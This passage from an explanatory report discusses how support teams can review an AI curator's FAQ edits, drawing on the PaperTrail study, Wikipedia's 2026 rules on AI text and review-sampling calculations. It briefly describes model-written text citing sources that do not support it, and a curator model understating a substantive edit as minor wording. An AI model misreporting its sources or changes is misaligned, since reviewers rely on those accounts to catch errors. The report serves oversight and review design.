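$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{LD}(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

Here LD is the smallest number of words that someone must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the texts' lengths in words. Common words such as "the" don't count. A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance.

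| Measure | Ordinary display | PaperTrail | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on its draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text more than they did without it. They complained most often about lack of time. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and several people found the screen cluttered. One participant said the time limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. A support worker with a queue of FAQ entries to approve would face much the same time pressure.

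The study doesn't show, however, that reviewers failed to correct errors. Reliance measures how much they changed, not whether the changes were right. A reviewer who fixed the only wrong number in a draft would score close to 1, while one who rewrote every sentence for style but kept the wrong number would score much lower. The researchers also didn't plant any errors in the drafts, so nobody knows how many the participants should have found. With only 26 participants, the test could easily have missed a small change in behaviour.

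The participants may also have been more careful than typical reviewers. Thirty-eight people finished the study, but the researchers excluded 12, including people who rushed through without using the tools and people who entered gibberish. Those exclusions are reasonable in an experiment that tests a display, but a company can't exclude the employees who approve everything without reading it.

Asking reviewers how much they trust the curator wouldn't show which of them rely on it most. With the ordinary display, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

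The most useful part of PaperTrail for a support team is probably the list of omitted claims. A reviewer who reads only the sentence "The shop does not take back opened software" has no reason to suspect a problem. If the screen also shows that the policy makes an exception for faulty discs, the omission is obvious. But the list depends on a model to find the claims. In two tests on scientific texts, the method recovered 62% and 88% of the claims in a reference list. The lower figure comes from a list that another model had written, so errors in that list may explain part of the gap. A reviewer can't assume that a sentence is complete just because the screen shows no omissions.

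### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia relies on volunteers to review new text on a far larger scale. Its English-language editors have responded mainly by trying to reduce how much model-written text needs checking. Since March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models* has prohibited editors from using models to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content, and they may use a model to translate articles from other languages. The guideline warns that a model asked only for corrections can still change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

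*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and nearly all supported it. The previous rule had banned only new articles that a model wrote from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that administrators were getting more and more reports about AI text and that "editors were being overwhelmed". German Wikipedia had adopted a stricter rule in February, voting 208 to 108 to prohibit text that a model has created or edited, including on discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

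Bots have made routine edits to Wikipedia since 2002, but a person has to approve and supervise each bot. This works because a simple bot does the same task every time, so people who review the program can largely predict its edits. A language model that rewrites a page can make a different mistake each time, so a company can't rely on a single approval in the same way.

Staff at Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, had been spot-checking the editors' work, mainly to make sure that the citations were real. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that an AI detector then flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, and about half the staff spent a month reviewing them. More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed because they contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that didn't contain the information. Checking only whether the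 sources existed would have missed this. Wiki Education also found that cleaning up the articles took far longer than writing them.

The volunteers of WikiProject AI Cleanup do similar work across English Wikipedia. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the project's guide recommends that volunteers start with a suspicious sentence and check whether the cited source supports it. If it doesn't, they look at the article's first version and the same editor's other recent additions, because one bad edit often leads to more. In an article about a beetle, the project found real sources in German and French that had little to do with the text, and the French one was about a different species.

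Detectors only help volunteers decide where to look. 林 notes that even a very high AI score isn't enough for Wikipedia's fast-track deletion, because people sometimes write in the same style and detectors make mistakes. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a follow-up six months later, likewise describes the detector as a way to choose text for further checks, not as proof.

It's too early to tell how well the ban works. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports that Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of the cleanup project, told IEEE Spectrum that a detector had flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu thinks the new rules may explain the fall, but newer models whose text is harder to detect may also explain it. The early 2026 figure may also include weeks before the March guideline. Lebleu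 says that invented references have become much rarer, but citations that don't support the text remain extremely common.

A support team can't adopt Wikipedia's ban and keep its AI curator, but it can adopt Wikipedia's check, in which a person opens the source and looks for the claim. Another editor in the cleanup project has built an AI tool that makes a first pass at this check, but IBTimes UK quotes Lebleu's warning that the tool won't always be right.

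### How much can a team review?

Suppose the support team's curator receives 20 new sources a day. If each source leads to edits on 10 to 15 pages, as Karpathy estimates, the curator would make 200 to 300 edits a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take the team about 7 to 10 hours, which is a full day's work for at least one person.

Two minutes may be enough to check a changed number against the policy, but not to check a page that combines several documents. CLAIRE's annotators took 6.5 minutes per fact. At that rate, reviewing the same edits would take about 22 to 33 hours a day, the work of three or four people. Those annotators were looking for conflicts anywhere in Wikipedia, so checking against one named source should be quicker, but one edit can change several facts.

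The team could instead review only the riskiest edits or a random sample. To compare these options, consider a made-up example in which 10 of a day's 250 edits contain an error. The team classes 50 edits as risky, for instance because they change a price or a deadline, and these contain six of the 10 errors. A reviewer takes two minutes per edit and notices 80% of the errors in the edits they read.

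| Method | Edits read | Time | Errors caught, on average | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 250 | 8 h 20 min | 8.0 | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Review by risk | 50 | 1 h 40 min | 4.8 | Every error in an edit that looks harmless |
| Random sample | 50 | 1 h 40 min | 1.6 | Most errors, because nobody reads 200 of the edits |
| Risky edits plus 20 others at random | 70 | 2 h 20 min | 5.1 | Most errors in edits that look harmless |

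Full review catches the most errors only if the reviewer checks the last edit as carefully as the first. If reading 250 edits in a row cuts the share of errors they notice to 50%, full review catches five errors, about as many as the combined method catches in less than a third of the time. PaperTrail's results give some reason to expect this kind of problem, since many of its participants said time pressure limited their checking.

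Full review also delays urgent corrections if every edit must wait for approval. If the legal department shortens the refund period, for example, the correction to the FAQ could wait for hours behind spelling changes while the chatbot still gives customers the old 30-day limit. So even a team that plans to review every edit should start with the most important ones.

Review by risk depends on how well the team recognises risky edits. In the example, the edits classed as risky were six times as likely as the others to contain an error (12% against 2%). If the classification were no better than chance, those 50 edits would contain two errors, and reviewing them would catch no more than a random sample. Asking the curator to rate the risk of its own edits is dangerous for the same reason as self-checking. A model that has misunderstood the exception for faulty discs will probably describe removing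 it as a minor change in wording.

Simple rules in code would avoid some of this. They could send a person every edit to the pages customers read most, and any other edit that changes a number or date, removes a page, or deletes a word such as "unless", "only" or "except". They would still miss an error with no obvious sign, like a sentence that applies one country's returns law to another.

A random sample is a poor way to catch individual errors, but it can show how many the other methods are missing. In the combined method, the team checks 20 apparently harmless edits a day, which comes to 400 over 20 working days. If 2% of these edits contain an error, the sample should include about eight. The 95% margin of error is

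$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{400}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points either way. The team would know that the error rate was probably between about 0.6% and 3.4%. That is precise enough to notice if a new version of the model makes 6% of these edits wrong, but not a rise from 2% to 3%.

The sample can also reveal types of error that the rules don't cover. If reviewers find a page that applies the wrong country's law, they can add a rule for pages that mention a country, then look for older edits with the same problem. Wikipedia's volunteers look for related errors by checking the same editor's other additions. In a company, one curator makes all the edits, so the team would have to search by source or model version, which requires good records of both for each edit. If the errors are widespread, somebody has to decide whether to correct the pages one by one or roll them back.

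It probably makes sense for most companies to hold risky edits until a person approves them, let the others go live, and check a sample of those afterwards. But reviewers will count only the errors they notice. If they notice 80% of errors, a true error rate of 2% will look like 1.6%, and if they approve everything unread, they will report no errors. A team could measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding known mistakes to the review queue, such as an incorrect refund period of 41 days on a draft page that customers can't see.
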